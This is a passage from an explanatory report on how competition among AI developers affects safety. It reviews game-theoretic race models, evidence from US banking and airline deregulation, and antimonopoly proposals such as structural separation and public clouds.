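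The effect of adding a firm also depends on what resources and danger the new firm adds. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divided a fixed pool of resources among more firms. In Gan's model each firm has its own computing power, but the baseline scales the danger so that three firms moving at a given speed are no more dangerous than one. If each firm instead adds its own full source of danger, the hurdle is 7.5% with two firms, 8.3% with three and 8.0% with four. A fourth firm makes the other three slightly more careful, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated because there is one more firm where something can go wrong.

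### Restraint by one firm, safety spending and publication

If a government can do neither of these things, one responsible firm might still lower the risk by slowing down alone, but by much less than if every firm slowed down. Suppose one of three firms cuts its capability research to 0.06%. Its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If one firm pledges a milder limit of 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three kept to it.

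When one firm shows restraint, its rivals may not slow down. Near the point where all firms are equal, they slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with the value of surviving without it, and otherwise they speed up. The more firms there are, the larger the prize must be for them to slow down.

A requirement to spend more on safety has a similar weakness. Gan raises every firm's safety share from 5% to 25% and finds that they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. The risk falls to 54%, about as much as if one of the three firms disappeared. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4%.

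Firms also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if firms kept the same speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Gan applies this result to the safety audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, and concludes that they could lower risk without slowing the race.

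The model may overstate this response. Its firms earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so they lose nothing by diverting computing power from serving them. A real firm pays for its chips partly with revenue from customers, so it would probably divert less to go faster. A safety requirement would then work better than the 54% suggests.

The most surprising result concerns open research, which people often worry speeds AI up. Gan finds that if every firm published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace that a common rule would set, even without one. No firm could get ahead, because its rivals would have its discoveries as soon as it did. Each firm's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each firm would take into account all of the danger its research adds.

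This depends on firms publishing everything immediately. A firm that publishes after three months keeps a three-month lead, which in the baseline still improves its odds against a rival by about 25%. Firms could also keep their best research secret, and foreign developers could read whatever they published. People could also misuse published findings, a danger the model leaves out.

The AI Futures Project would use publication in a more limited way. It proposes that firms devote perhaps 25% of their computing power to safety research and publish nearly all the results. A firm that secretly used this allocation to improve its models would use up its own computing power and share the benefit with its competitors, so auditors wouldn't have to decide which research counts as safety. At least 70% would go to customers, leaving about 5% for capability research. By Gan's figures, three firms each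 limited to 5% would face a risk of 40%, before counting any benefit from the extra safety work.

### When two firms can hold back without a regulator

Firms in Gan's model choose their speed only once, so a firm cannot promise to slow down if its rival does, or threaten to speed up if the rival cheats. Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm game allows both.

In this model, the safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Each firm can *race* at top speed, *pause*, or *pace*, which means advancing at g so that it stays level with the threshold and runs no risk.

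The result depends on how the rate of disaster compares with two cutoffs:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. Even two firms that trusted each other completely would make more money by racing together.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both outcomes are stable. Each firm paces if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing isn't, because a firm can gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

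In one illustration, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But against a determined racer, a leader earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.345 by racing, and this small difference is enough to keep the race going.

In this middle range, a government might only have to convince each firm that the other will slow down, without forcing either to do so. The firms can then maintain the arrangement themselves by threatening to race forever if either one breaks it. Faster progress in safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain. The middle range also widens as β rises, so expectations matter in more cases when one firm's progress does more damage to the other.

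However, if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing because safety research would take too long to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh also consider only two firms, so their results don't show whether five could monitor one another equally well.

Monitoring is hard because the most capable models are often unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a model and deploying it, and a firm learns how good its rival's model is only at deployment. A firm that cheats can race undetected for the whole lag and build a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival then starts racing too, but never closes the gap because both firms now move at top speed.

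In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is below a maximum that depends heavily on the danger. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3, and a constant disaster rate above the threshold, raising the disaster rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times as long. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff it survives any lag. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms, such as staff from the research organization METR, could shorten the lag.

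Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), considers two firms that can't restart once they stop. When the danger is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they can't observe each other well, both keep going while each waits for the other to stop first.

Developers may also fail to act on evidence of danger. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two developers each receive private warnings and decide whether to share them. Both demand very strong evidence before they act because they fear losing their place in the race. If a developer shares only its most alarming evidence, its rival also has reason to suspect a trick.

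### When competition makes products safer

None of these models allows for customers who prefer a safer product. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a company that sells access to an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. In one example, the firms are travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency may lose its reputation or pay a penalty. Both the agencies and the model provider can pay for more safety training to make such accidents rarer.

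Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains nothing when business moves from one agency to another, but the agency does. If there are m firms and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1, then a given cut in a firm's costs is worth

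(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

times as much to that firm as to the industry. With γ = 0.5, this is 1.33 for two firms and 2.33 for five.

In this model, each firm invests less in safety as others enter, because it sells less and so saves less by making each sale safer. If accidents are inversely proportional to the amount of safety training, going from two firms to five in the same example reduces the level of safety each firm would choose to pay for by about 17%. The level that is most profitable for the industry as a whole falls even faster.

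The model provider, by contrast, invests more in safety when it has more customers, because it can sell the same improvement to all of them. With enough customers, it does all the safety training. Tsoy finds that the provider may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over fees and captures only part of the benefit.

All this competition is between companies that use AI models, so it has little direct bearing on the number of frontier developers. In an informal extension with several providers, Tsoy argues that competition among them would lower their fees and leave safety investment unchanged. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider also changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. A minimum safety standard raises investment, but a very strict one could make the business unprofitable and drive the provider out, in which case a rule about conduct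 would have changed the industry's structure.

Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks, and the results probably don't extend to them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that strong competition should lead developers to spend a good deal on preventing many kinds of accident, since customers pay partly for reliability. But catastrophes are rare and their probability is very uncertain, so work to prevent them gives a firm no dependable advantage over its rivals. A travel agency will notice if its chatbot keeps inventing refund policies, but it can't tell whether one model is slightly more likely than another to escape human control.

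### When cheaper computing power helps

A government can also influence a race through the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask when making it cheaper leads to more safety. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between an amount C for capability and an amount S for safety. In simplified notation, the odds that it avoids a disaster are proportional to

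S^a / C^(tb).

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a is how well safety work scales with computing power, b is how well capability work scales, and t is how much harder safety becomes as a system gets more capable. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both kinds of work, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(a − tb). With a and b both equal to 0.5, the odds rise by 19% if t is 0.5 and fall by 16% if t is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, cheaper computing power makes the race safer if a is greater than tb and more dangerous if a is less than tb.

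Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the effect of extra resources depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. Here the effect depends on the technology, and nobody has measured t for the systems people worry about most.

A subsidy for only one developer, by contrast, can push the risk of disaster toward zero if it is large enough, because the other developers effectively can't compete and the favored one has the resources to be both first and very safe. This creates a near-monopoly without a merger. A smaller subsidy may increase the danger, so a government that begins subsidizing one developer and then runs out of money could be worse off than if it had done nothing. The result for a large subsidy also assumes that the favored developer has no reason to hurry once it is sure of winning.

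Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the more careful developer often backfires. It helps reliably only if the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy and the loser of the race can't cause a disaster. If the careful developer differs only in being more afraid of a disaster, it's often better to subsidize its rival. The careful one won't cut many corners even when it is behind, while the reckless one becomes safer when it has a comfortable lead. Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, mostly with two developers, so there may be exceptions.

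### Which assumptions make the number of firms matter

The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions about whether firms gain from coming first and whether they bear the harm they cause. Gan's formulas allow each assumption to be changed separately. The table gives the hurdle in percent per month. Gan reports the three-firm figures, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
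|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Each firm counts all the harm its research adds | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Coming first brings no advantage | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

The number of firms matters much only when a firm can gain a lot by coming first and leave most of the harm to others. If firms counted all of the harm, their number would hardly affect how fast they go, and three firms would face a risk of 33%, compared with 75% in an ordinary race. If coming first brought no advantage, the number would matter a little, but even four firms would move slowly. Three firms would then face a risk of 12%.

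The contest between firms and their failure to count all the harm multiply each other, so the share of the danger due to the contest depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, but removing it when firms already count all the harm closes only 39%. With a starting risk of 25%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%.

Unlike frontier developers, Tsoy's travel agencies pay for their own accidents and compete for ordinary sales, so a safer product can win them business. Jensen and colleagues keep the prize for first place in their model, so a modest subsidy can make developers more reckless, while an overwhelming one can make them safer.

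Governments can make a company pay for its chatbot's bad advice, for example through fines or lawsuits. These work less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company can't lose more than it has. For harms of that size, a government would have to reduce the advantage of coming first, limit the speed of every firm, or accept that each additional competitor may make the race more dangerous.

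## Competition and safety in banking and airlines

Formal models of the AI race make assumptions about how firms respond to competition. Testing those assumptions would require data on whether developers spend less on safety when they have more rivals, and no published study appears to have measured that.

Gaps in developers' own records are a large part of why it is hard to measure how competition affects AI safety work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety. But Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the estimate rests on best-effort labels for a single week, and that the company plans its computing power as one pool rather than by type of work. An estimate for one week at one firm can't show whether the share fell as competition grew.

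Another approach is to count publications. *How much of AI labs research is safety* collects the titles of research that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published, uses a language model to judge whether each is about safety, and estimates how the safety share of each company's research has changed over time. Someone could compare those trends with changes in competition. However, a company can publish a lot of safety research while spending little on it. The lists also differ, since DeepMind's is an index of papers and the others are mostly posts on company websites.

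The closest thing to direct evidence is a game experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which players chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players also responded to what their opponent had just done, so their taste for risk doesn't fully explain their choices. The results support the basic idea of a race, but the players had no customers, lawyers or safety staff to restrain them.

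Banking and aviation have much longer records. In both industries, the US government once restricted competition and then largely stopped, while continuing to regulate safety.

### Banks with something to lose

A bank's charter is its license to operate, and its charter value is the profit its owners expect to earn from that license. They lose that value if the bank fails. Limits on competition raise expected profits and so give the owners more reason to avoid failure.

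This matters because deposit insurance removes another restraint on risk-taking. When the government guarantees deposits, savers have little reason to ask what a bank does with their money. If the bank also pays the same insurance premium whatever risks it takes, its owners keep the profits from a successful gamble and leave much of the loss from a failed one to the insurer.

Suppose a hypothetical bank can lend carefully and earn $1 million a year, or make risky loans that earn $3 million nine times out of ten and ruin it otherwise. The risky loans raise this year's expected profit by 0.9 × 3 − 1 = $1.7 million but bring a 10% chance of losing the bank's charter, so they pay only if the charter is worth less than $17 million. At a discount rate of 5%, a charter that earns $1 million a year is worth $20 million, so the bank lends carefully.

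Now suppose new competitors reduce the bank's profits by $0.5 million a year whichever loans it makes. The charter's value falls to $10 million, while the value needed to deter the gamble barely changes, at $17.5 million, so the bank gambles even though its managers are no greedier than before.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this argument to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of 50 years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition had reduced charter values, and that banks had responded by taking riskier assets and holding less capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses). Keeley tested this with data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, using the ratio of a bank's market value to its book value to indicate its charter value. Banks with higher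 ratios held more capital relative to their assets. They also paid lower interest on large, uninsured certificates of deposit, which suggests that investors considered them safer.

The pattern fits the theory, but factors other than competition could explain it. A well-run bank may have a high market value and lend carefully even if it faces many rivals. The early 1980s also brought a recession and very high interest rates, which would have hurt banks under any rules on entry.

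### Protected profits or a capital requirement

*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Requirements* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) compares two ways to keep banks careful. A regulator can require banks to hold more capital, or it can cap the interest they pay depositors. The cap is formally a rule about conduct, but it works much like a limit on entry because it stops banks from competing away their profits.

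Capital gives the owners more to lose. In the example above, the bank with more competitors would need $7.5 million of capital to stay careful, if capital cost no more than deposits. But owners usually expect a higher return than depositors do, so a capital requirement also lowers the bank's profits and so the value of its charter. If capital costs two percentage points a year more than deposits, the bank needs about $12.9 million. If it costs five points more, each extra dollar of capital lowers the charter's value by a dollar, so no requirement is large enough. A ceiling on deposit rates that restored the lost $0.5 million a year would make the bank careful without extra capital.

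Hellmann and colleagues conclude that capital requirements alone are an inefficient way to control risk when banks compete freely for deposits, and that adding a ceiling on deposit interest rates can do better. Depositors then earn less interest and may move their money to funds the ceiling does not cover, as American savers did in the 1970s.

Other rules can undermine their own purpose in the same way capital requirements can. *Bank Regulation and Risk Taking Incentives* points out that restricting banks' activities may reduce risk directly but also change charter value. It cites cross-country research by Barth and colleagues, who found that banking crises were more likely where such restrictions were stricter. A safety rule for AI developers could likewise reduce the future profits that make them cautious, although nobody has shown that this effect is large.

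### The case that concentration makes banks riskier

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, object that the charter-value models include only competition for deposits. Banks also compete to make loans, and a bank with few rivals can charge borrowers higher interest rates, which may lead them to take more risk.

A business borrows $100 and can choose between a project that returns $115 for certain and one that returns $123 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the interest rate is 5%, the owner keeps $10 from the safe project and an average of $9 from the risky one. At 10%, the owner keeps $5 from the safe project and an average of $6.50 from the risky one, and so chooses the risky one. A bank that raises its rate loses money on this borrower, but it may earn more from its other borrowers. A banker in a concentrated market can therefore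 end up with riskier loans without choosing a riskier type of lending.

Higher rates also bring in more money from the borrowers who do repay. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, account for this effect and find that the relationship can be U-shaped, with the risk of failure first falling and then rising as banks enter a concentrated market.

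The data haven't settled whether competition makes banks less safe. *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found fewer crises in those with more concentrated banking systems, but also in those with fewer restrictions on bank entry and activities. Concentration therefore seems a poor measure of how much competition banks face, since a few large banks can still compete hard if others are free to enter.

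*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Zigraiova and Havranek, 2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relationship, on average, between competition and stability. The results depended systematically on how researchers had defined the two terms. An average near zero could hide strong effects in opposite directions in different countries, but it is still hard to reconcile with the view that reducing the number of banks reliably makes them safer.

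### US airlines after 1978

Until 1978, a federal agency called the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. Congress phased out those controls over the next few years. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates safety, kept its powers throughout.

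Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying*, reports that airlines had 54% fewer accidents per million flights in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before, though many people had expected them to skimp on safety. Passengers' risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

Flying had been getting safer for decades, so the harder question is whether safety would have improved faster without deregulation. Rose extended the 1955–77 trend and found that later accident rates stayed close to it, although those for 1987–90 were slightly above it. A separate study of fatalities at major airlines from 1964 to 1986 also found no harm from deregulation, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets.

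Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, reached a less reassuring result by extending the trend from 1960–78, when jets and better air traffic control made flying much safer. The accident rate leveled off around 1980 and was well above that trend by the mid-1990s. Fatalities per passenger mile kept falling, partly because flights had become longer and most of the danger is in takeoff and landing. Savage thinks the accident rate stalled because safety technology had stopped advancing, and considers it a stretch to blame deregulation for that.

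The causes of accidents also give little sign that airlines skimped on maintenance. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, compared with 54% for all accidents, whereas neglected maintenance would be expected to increase equipment failure's share. Airlines did leave more time between workshop visits for their jet engines, but Rose cites a study of engine histories that found no increase in the chance of an engine shutting down.

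The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety*, another free-market account, counts 46 fatal accidents involving US carriers in the 1970s, 30 in the 1990s and nine in the ten years to about 2015. By then mergers had again reduced the number of large airlines, so supporters of either view could cite the improvement as evidence.

### Profits, new airlines and inspectors

Particular airlines could be less safe than the overall record suggests. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accidents of 35 large airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins a year earlier, allowing for differences such as the number of flights and the airline's experience. An airline whose margin was five percentage points higher had about 5% fewer accidents the following year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The relationship was strongest at small and midsize airlines and may not exist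 at the very largest.

This fits the idea that a firm with little to lose takes more risk, but it could also mean that poorer airlines couldn't afford newer planes. Savage points out that three quarters of the data predate deregulation, when richer airlines may have bought safer jets sooner. Rose says the result "does not argue for or against economic deregulation". To settle the case for deregulation, one would also need to know how it changed profits and whether airlines had been spending too much or too little on safety beforehand.

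In a 1986 survey by their union, about half of the pilots who responded thought that their aircraft had too many parts with postponed maintenance. The union was hardly neutral, but pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to say that deregulation had harmed safety, and a general dislike of deregulation explains that difference less easily.

How the safety of new airlines compares with that of established ones depends on the measure. In 1979–86, passengers on a group of 19 new airlines had a one in 870,000 risk of dying per flight, many times the risk on established airlines. But only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, each from a single crash, and most studies found that new airlines had no more accidents overall. For 1991–95, Savage found that new airlines had a 50% higher rate of accidents and incidents than established jet airlines.

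Savage turned these differences into a rough estimate of the lives that deregulation cost and saved each year:

| Effect of deregulation | Change in deaths per year |
|---|---|
| New jet airlines | +1.3 |
| Airlines in financial trouble | +2.5 |
| Small commuter planes replacing jets | +5.2 to +8 |
| People flying instead of driving | −200 to −300 |

The last line is much larger than the others because deregulation made flying cheaper, and people who flew instead of driving were far safer. The figure depends on an estimate that deregulation reduced car travel by 2.2%, which could be far wrong. But even if deregulation prevented only a tenth as many road deaths, that would still outweigh the extra deaths in the air. Counting only plane crashes would therefore miss most of deregulation's effect on safety.

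The FAA's staff kept shrinking while the number of airlines grew, so the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. The agency admitted that it did few routine inspections while it was busy certifying new airlines. It began to recover in 1984 with a series of major audits that led to large fines. Accident rates from those years show no sign of harm, but Savage thinks America was lucky to avoid a major fatal crash at one of the failing airlines. The problem returned in 1996, when a crash near Miami exposed poor maintenance at the new airline ValuJet and poor oversight by the FAA.

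Commuter airlines offer better evidence that safety rules can work while an industry grows. In 1978, the year of deregulation, the FAA tightened its requirements for their pilots, maintenance and equipment. The airlines' passenger death rate in 1979–85 was less than half that of 1970–78, and most of the improvement was in the kinds of accidents the new rules addressed. The airlines were also replacing piston-engine planes with larger turboprops, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the rules.

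### Why other industries don't race to the bottom

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that regulation, industry standards, legal liability and customers stop companies in other fast-moving industries, such as pharmaceuticals, from continually cutting safety to beat each other to market. These pressures make companies bear much of the cost of their failures, so although competition still rewards speed, a company that becomes too careless loses more than it gains.

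Investors and passengers can penalize an airline for a crash, but the penalties are uneven. Rose (1991) cites a study which found that after crashes in which the pilot was at fault, the airline's market value fell by an average of about 2.3%, or $31 million in 1990 dollars, over two days. Higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of the loss. Passengers seem to have added little to the penalty before deregulation. After deregulation, a fatal crash may have reduced an airline's traffic by 10–15% of one month's total, perhaps because passengers had more alternatives. That estimate is based on only 13 crashes and is statistically weak.

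Customers also forget quickly. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of passengers who booked in the following two weeks avoided that model. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10% of normal. The clearest penalty for a manufacturer came after an earlier DC-10 crash, in Chicago in 1979. McDonnell Douglas lost about 10% of its market value in four days and another 10% when the FAA grounded the whole fleet. Rose suspects that investors were responding more to the regulator than to any damage to the company's reputation.

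Askell and colleagues expect all these restraints to be weaker for AI. Customers, regulators and even the company that built a model can't easily judge how safe it is. Many of the people AI harms will not be its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed or hard to trace. A very large loss could also exceed what a company or its insurer can pay.

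Where outside penalties are weak, companies might still cooperate by each maintaining an acceptable level of safety work while competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues think this is more likely if the companies trust one another, if all gain a lot from cooperation and lose a lot without it, and if cheating brings little advantage and does little harm to companies that keep their word. They add that being first may matter less than people assume, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

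### How far the comparison carries

Researchers could study airline safety only because airlines had many accidents, and even then the data were thin. The average airline in Rose's sample had 1.35 accidents a year but only one fatal accident every six years, so Rose mainly analyzed fatal and nonfatal accidents together. Researchers can't use this method to estimate how competition affects the rate of AI catastrophes, because none have happened.

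Airline crashes are also limited in scale and mostly insured. The Chicago crash, then the worst in US history, killed 273 people. Bank failures are a closer match for AI because they can spread through loans and panics, but governments can repay depositors and rebuild a banking system. In its 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Insurers could not cover a loss on that scale, and regulators could not use it to improve the rules.

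The charter-value argument is also harder to apply to AI, because a careful developer may lose its future profits to a faster rival, whereas a careful bank can expect to keep its charter. Suppose that, in the banking example, careful lending carried a 15% chance of losing the whole business to a competitor, while the gamble still failed only 10% of the time. A more valuable charter would then make the gamble more attractive, because the bank would be more likely to keep it by gambling. Protecting a developer's profits should therefore encourage caution only if the protection also covers developers that fall behind.

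The comparison works better for ordinary AI failures, such as bad advice or service outages, which happen often. It may also help with rarer dangers if developers report near misses. In the 1980s, the airlines in Rose's sample reported about 87 hazardous incidents and three accidents per million flights, so researchers had many more incidents than accidents to study. But the incident reports were less reliable than accident records, because a careful airline might report more of its incidents and appear more dangerous than a careless one.

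## The antimonopoly programme: more rivals and public-utility rules

The Civil Aeronautics Board was part of a long American tradition of public-utility regulation, in which regulators also decided whom railroads, telephone companies and power companies had to serve, what they could charge and which other businesses they could own. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue for bringing much of that tradition back for AI. They worry mainly that a few companies control the chips, data centers and models that everyone else's AI products depend on.

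They call their approach antimonopoly because it goes beyond antitrust lawsuits to include public investment, publicly owned services, cooperatives and rules that shape a market in advance. They leave out the Civil Aeronautics Board's limits on entry because they want more firms.

### What an AI oligopoly could do

Narechania and Sitaraman expect AI's oligopolies, or markets with only a few sellers, to behave as earlier ones did, including in how they set prices. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so it could charge monopoly prices or turn customers away, although Narechania and Sitaraman don't accuse it of doing either. They have more evidence about the chipmaker TSMC, which put Apple's orders ahead of other customers' during a chip shortage. In cloud computing, they cite an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that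 the top 50 public software companies could add about $100 billion to their combined market value by running their own servers. Many stay with their cloud provider because moving is difficult and expensive.

A company that supplies its own competitors can do more damage. OpenAI sells other businesses access to its models and also makes applications that compete with theirs, so it could give its own applications better prices or earlier access to new models. A supplier can also copy what others have built, as Amazon did in 2019 when it launched a cloud database based on the open-source MongoDB. If investors expect this often, they may stop funding startups that come too close to a dominant company's business, an area venture capitalists call the "kill zone".

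Other harms affect people who never buy AI. When many organizations depend on one supplier, a single failure can stop them all. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage in November 2026 that affected healthcare, schools, policing and government services around the world. Narechania and Sitaraman also fear that a few model providers could influence which facts and topics people see, and that rich companies will lobby against any rule that restrains them.

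Narechania and Sitaraman even connect concentration with harms that people usually treat as matters of conduct, such as bias. If the maker of a facial recognition system has driven out its rivals, a police force unhappy with the system's errors can't switch to another supplier. They say only that competition might help. That caution seems right, because the people the system misidentifies aren't the ones who choose it.

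Most of their evidence comes from chips, cloud computing and older digital markets. It therefore supports concern about the AI industry's suppliers more strongly than criticism of the frontier developers, whose prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running their models.

### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

Antitrust law already forbids some of these abuses, but Narechania and Sitaraman think it is too narrow and too slow. A hypothetical cloud company that also sells a chatbot could use what lawyers call a price squeeze. Each chatbot customer costs the company $40 in computing power and $20 in everything else. It charges other chatbot companies $80 for the same computing power and sells its own chatbot for $90. It makes $30 per customer, while a rival that matches its price and has the same other costs loses $10.

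The rival would struggle to win a case over this in an American court. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim from internet providers that bought network access from AT&T, because AT&T had no duty to sell them wholesale access. Predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive competitors out, would be no easier to prove, since the cloud company in the example isn't selling below its own cost. Even if it were, the rival would have to show that the company could later earn back its losses. The "essential facilities" doctrine would make a monopolist share something that its rivals need and cannot reproduce, but the Supreme Court has never formally recognized it.

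Lawsuits also take years, and the rivals may have closed by the time a court rules. Each suit deals with one company and needs someone willing to bring it, and a startup that rents its chips from Amazon has an obvious reason not to sue Amazon. A rule made in advance covers every company at once, and an agency with technical staff can revise it as the industry changes.

Narechania and Sitaraman give a similar answer to people who would rather wait until the technology settles down. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a new technology to control it, and its makers are too powerful to control once it is familiar. They think regulators know enough about AI to start, because the costs and scarce inputs behind the industry's concentration don't change with each new model. They accept that a badly designed rule could keep newcomers out, so the case for acting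 early depends on how well the rule is designed.

### What each tool would change

Structural separation bans a company from operating in two layers of an industry at once. Narechania and Sitaraman base their proposal on a 1906 law that barred railroads from carrying most goods made by companies they had a stake in, so that railroads would have no reason to favor their own freight. In AI, they most want to separate cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it.

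Google would have to choose between renting out data centers and developing its Gemini models. Whoever owned the data centers would no longer have a reason to give Gemini's developers better terms than Anthropic, which also rents from Google. If the rule covered part ownership, as the railroad law did, Google and Amazon would also have to sell their stakes in Anthropic. Narechania and Sitaraman would let companies combine chips and cloud computing for now, because designing them together may have technical benefits. If regulators barred companies in those two layers from owning businesses in the layers above, Nvidia couldn't buy Hugging Face.

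Separation is fairly easy to enforce, since a company is either in the forbidden business or out of it. But it can have awkward side effects. SpaceX develops its own models and also rents a data center to Anthropic, so Anthropic might lose that computing power under a strict rule. Separation also leaves the cloud company's market power in place. In the price-squeeze example, the chatbot would become an independent business that pays $80 for computing power like everyone else and has to charge at least $100 to break even. The favoritism would end, but customers would pay $10 more unless the cloud company cut its price.

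Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore add a duty to serve all customers on equal, published terms, sometimes with regulated prices. They consider this duty second best on its own, because regulators would have to monitor how a company treats each customer. The duty also does little to prevent a price squeeze. The cloud company could charge its own chatbot division the same $80. The chatbot division would then report a loss of $10 per customer, but the cloud division would report a profit of $40, so the company would still make $30.

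An equal-terms rule could have more effect in the chip market. Narechania and Sitaraman cite reports that Nvidia prefers not to give large allocations to companies trying to compete with it. Under the rule, Nvidia would have to divide scarce chips by a neutral method, such as in proportion to orders. A new developer could then get chips without winning Nvidia's favor.

Applying the same rule to models could be dangerous. If OpenAI had to sell its newest model to everyone, it would need an exception for customers it suspected of planning cyberattacks. Narechania and Sitaraman accept limited exceptions to such duties, and suggest that making cloud and model providers liable for misuse would encourage them to screen their customers. But a company could also abuse such an exception to refuse customers it should serve.

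Interoperability rules make it easier to switch suppliers or combine their services. American phone companies, for example, must let customers keep their numbers when they leave. A common interface for AI models would let a business move its product from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting its software, although it would still have to test the new model's behaviour. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to use federated learning, a technique in which several companies train one shared model while each keeps its own data. OpenAI would then have to share what its model learns from its huge number of users, and would lose an advantage that Korinek and Vipra consider real but modest.

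A public option is a government service that competes with private ones. A public cloud would give researchers and small companies an alternative to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and might hold prices down a little. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that the National AI Research Resource, a US plan to give researchers computing power, could strengthen those companies if the government rents capacity from them. A public cloud would also have to be very large to help a frontier developer. To supply a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, it would need the equivalent of about 174,000 H100 chips. So a public cloud would have done little to free OpenAI from its exclusive contract with Microsoft in 2024.

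Cooperatives change who owns a company. If the developers who share models on Hugging Face owned it, they could turn down Nvidia's offer and stop the site from favoring any one chip designer. Financing a frontier AI company this way would be much harder.

Subsidies can also change an industry's structure, even unintentionally. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to American semiconductors. The government wanted at least two large manufacturing clusters but didn't require two independent companies to run them. Narechania and Sitaraman would make competition a criterion for awarding subsidies.

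### What the authorities have done

Competition authorities have so far acted mainly on cloud computing and office software. The European Union has gone furthest. The European Commission's December 8 notice, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026), brings cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act for the first time. That law puts special duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers.

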